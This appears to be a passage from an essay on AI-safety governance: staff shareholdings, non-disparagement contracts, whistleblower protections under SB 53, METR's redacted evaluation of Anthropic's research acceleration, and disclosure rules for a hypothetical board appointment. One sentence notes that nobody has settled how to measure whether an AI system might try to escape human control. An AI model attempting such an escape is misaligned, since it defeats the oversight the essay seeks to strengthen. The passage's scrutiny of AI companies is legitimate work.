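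Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now and to reconsider once he knew the job better. He agreed that they created a real conflict of interest, especially if Anthropic ever had to consider leaving the AI race. Against this he weighed the good he could do by donating the money, his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He was unsure what the general rule should be. If everyone expected safety staff to refuse shares, they would earn much less than the engineers who make models more powerful, and some good researchers would take the engineering jobs instead. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, which seems the best solution, but the company would have to agree.

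Employees may also need permission to give their shares away. A former OpenAI employee wrote that the company hadn't allowed staff to donate their shares or give them to a colleague, so the employee made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of their own. A pledge removes much of the private benefit, but some conflict remains until somebody sells the shares. If the researcher with $5 million has promised everything to a children's hospital, the same fall in price costs the hospital $500,000, which she may find harder to accept than a loss of her own.

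Recusal, or staying out of a decision because of a conflicting interest, works for narrow conflicts. Christiano can advise a US government center on other matters while staying out of its model evaluations. Recusal doesn't work when a conflict affects nearly every decision. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after his wife had helped to found a competitor, and employees with shares can't recuse themselves from every decision that might affect the share price. Recusal also depends on disclosure, because colleagues can't ask someone to step aside over a conflict they don't know about.

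### Contracts that forbid criticism

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024), it gave them little time to decide and forbade them to reveal that the clauses existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticise the company was satisfied or had been silenced. A lawyer on the effective altruism forum thought the agreements were probably unenforceable, but few people would test that in court with most of their savings at stake. Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

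After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms that May, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares, would not do so, and would not enforce the ban on criticism.

A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, counted more than 500 people who might have signed non-disparagement agreements and only five who had publicly reported their release. Some of the former staff on its list had taken senior jobs at the British and American AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, where they helped to evaluate AI companies or shape the rules for them. The list couldn't show who had signed. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone and that most people hadn't announced it. She made an exception for agreements that also barred OpenAI from criticising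 the employee, such as Sutskever's.

Christiano was on the list, but he didn't publicly confirm that he had signed until a reader asked him in September 2026. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none, and he disagreed with his critics' reading of the agreement. Without shares, he had less to lose by speaking. Still, anyone who takes a public job evaluating AI companies should disclose such a contract at the start, whether or not it changes what they say.

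Anthropic had put similar clauses into some severance agreements. After Habryka raised the matter in 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the clauses conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing them, people who had signed were free to say so, and the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise protects criticism about safety, so a former employee with a different complaint may still have to keep quiet.

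### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they were worried about were not yet illegal.

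California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, the following year. Its whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026 and only partly meet the letter's four demands.

| What the signers asked companies to do | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never punish it by withholding earned pay | Developers can't use contracts to stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to officials or to certain people inside the company |
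| Set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | The largest developers must have an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about reports every quarter |
| Let staff raise concerns openly as long as they protect trade secrets | Nothing comparable |
| Not retaliate against people who make confidential information public after other routes have failed | No protection for telling journalists or the public |

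SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A product engineer who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of other laws. SB 53 covers safety staff's reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators. That gap matters after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who said it was over how he had communicated with METR.

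Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of security flaws even when the flaws break no law, and void any agreement to waive these rights. If the bill doesn't pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even good laws help only people who know about them. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of the developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

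### How honest are safety advocates?

Whistleblower law only helps people speak out if they are already honest. In an online debate about the safety movement's integrity, one participant guessed that you were more likely to meet a deliberate attempt to mislead you in the movement than in a typical university department, church or political party. Only AI companies and the American military seemed worse to them. The participant argued that other groups repeat plenty of false claims but seldom plan how to change what people believe, whereas safety advocates are competent, judge actions by their results, and do plan. The main example was FTX.

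Someone who had spent ten years in the movement said they had never seen this. Their organisation tested its explanations on volunteers and rewrote whatever confused them, but it also stated its uncertainties and would discuss experiments that weakened its case. The critic replied that most people leave out the uncertainties and the unfavourable experiments. Another participant thought self-deception was more common, because people who find a claim useful gradually stop questioning it.

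Nobody in the debate had measured any of this, and the critic counted AI company employees as about half of the movement, which somewhat blurs the comparison with AI companies. But the exchange suggests a workable standard, that testing a message is honest if it helps listeners understand what the speaker believes and dishonest if the speaker picks claims for their effect. A listener can check by asking an advocate for the best evidence against their position.

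Christiano suggested a similar check on companies in 2018. A company would mark some of its public statements as especially reliable, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. For example, readers would see a promise of computing power for safety research quite differently if it had forty staff objections attached. The scheme would fail if employees doubted their anonymity, or if managers stopped marking important statements.

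### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders can also ask to see the evidence themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, the feedback loop that Christiano fears. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try those models.

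Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR the access Amodei had promised in September. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic doesn't ask this of its own safety staff.

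Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

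In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may lead nowhere. Someone relying on leaked remarks from staff could have been badly misled.

METR was free to publish its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could only disclose the removal and describe the missing material in general terms, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. McCandlish,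 by then the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The reason is plausible, and anyone who fears a race should take it seriously. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to withhold information that would help a rival, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. A second evaluator or a government body could examine the removed evidence without passing it to competitors. Anthropic could also release it after a year or two, when it would be much less useful to rivals.

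Anthropic influenced what METR looked at as well as what it published. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. After OpenAI broke its promise to its Superalignment team, that division is one of the things outsiders most want verified.

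One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In its pilot study of four developers earlier in 2026, METR had let any company withdraw without the public finding out. Partly to keep good relations, it had also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were not solid or important enough to defend.

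A reviewer can still criticize the company that invited it. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR's criticism of the next report, in August, was more serious. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR couldn't have caught this difference without access to the private version. According to Brinsa, METR also calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence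 may have been literally true, but it was more reassuring than the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, thinks the enthusiasm for auditors is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that the field can develop standards without relying on judgements that nobody else can examine. METR's 1.97 supports her argument, because publishing that one number was enough to show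 what was wrong with a carefully worded sentence. Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, though, and it is better for a reviewer inside the company to check it than for nobody to.

### What funders and companies should publish

Carlsmith's old team at Open Philanthropy set a good standard for funders. It wanted its reasoning about AI to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the foundation could follow it, then either agree or say where it had gone wrong. The team knew that most people would never read its long reports, but a few could check parts of them on everyone else's behalf.

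Published reasoning is most useful when it includes the funder's own interests and someone later reports what happened. Open Philanthropy's 2017 page on OpenAI disclosed its personal ties but had no follow-up explaining what the board seat had achieved. Now that some funders' wealth depends on Anthropic, a grant page for an organisation that evaluates AI companies should also disclose whether the funder, or a nonprofit it supports, owns shares in any of those companies.

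Political money is harder to follow because many politically active nonprofits in the United States, unlike super PACs, don't have to name their donors. A company can volunteer the information, as OpenAI partly did in its June 2026 statement on super PACs. Companies can also help political groups in ways other than giving money, so a useful statement would include the executives who had advised one.

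Federal lobbying reports show which bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but not which changes it wanted. Anthropic could therefore circulate its draft bill in Congress without putting the text on any public record. Even Carlsmith, who was about to join the company, wrote that he didn't know the details of its policy advocacy. Companies could publish their position on each bill, and any text they send to legislators, within two weeks. They would lose some room to bargain, but their safety staff could see whether the company was asking for what the staff believed in.

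### Checking one appointment

Suppose Nadia runs an institute that tests AI models. A donor provides $3 million of the institute's $5 million annual budget and also owns $40 million of shares in an AI company. At the donor's suggestion, a rival of that company offers Nadia one of the nine seats on its board. She believes that advanced AI could kill most people and wants the seat so she can argue for slower releases.

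| What to disclose | Who should disclose it | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Her fears and what she hopes to change | Nadia | The board before it votes on her, and the public when the company announces the appointment |
| The $3 million a year and the donor's part in suggesting her | Nadia and the donor | The same |
| The donor's shares in the rival | The donor | The same |
| Her pay, her powers, the length of her term and who can remove her | The company | The public, with the announcement |
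| Any limit on what she may say, during her term or afterwards | The company | The public, with the announcement |
| Which decisions she will stay out of | Nadia and the company | Directors, staff and the public, before her first meeting |
| The main event that would make her resign | Nadia | The public, before her first meeting |
| Any change to the above, and how often she stayed out of a vote | The company | The public, within a month for changes and once a year for votes |

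The board's debates and the weaknesses of unreleased models can stay private. Her institute should also stop evaluating the company, since few people would believe a favourable report about a company that the institute's head helps govern.

Disclosing the donor's shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Whenever Nadia votes to delay a model, she may enrich the donor, who provides 60% of her institute's funding, even if his money didn't affect her vote. She can't stay out of every decision that affects a competitor, because hardly any important ones would be left. Either the donor should sell the shares or the institute should replace his money before she takes the seat. If neither is possible, she should leave the institute or turn down the seat.

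Suppose he sells the shares, she joins the board, and he phones her the night before a vote to argue for a delay. He is entitled to his opinion, and he may be right. She should tell the other directors about the call before they vote, so they know where the argument came from when she makes it.
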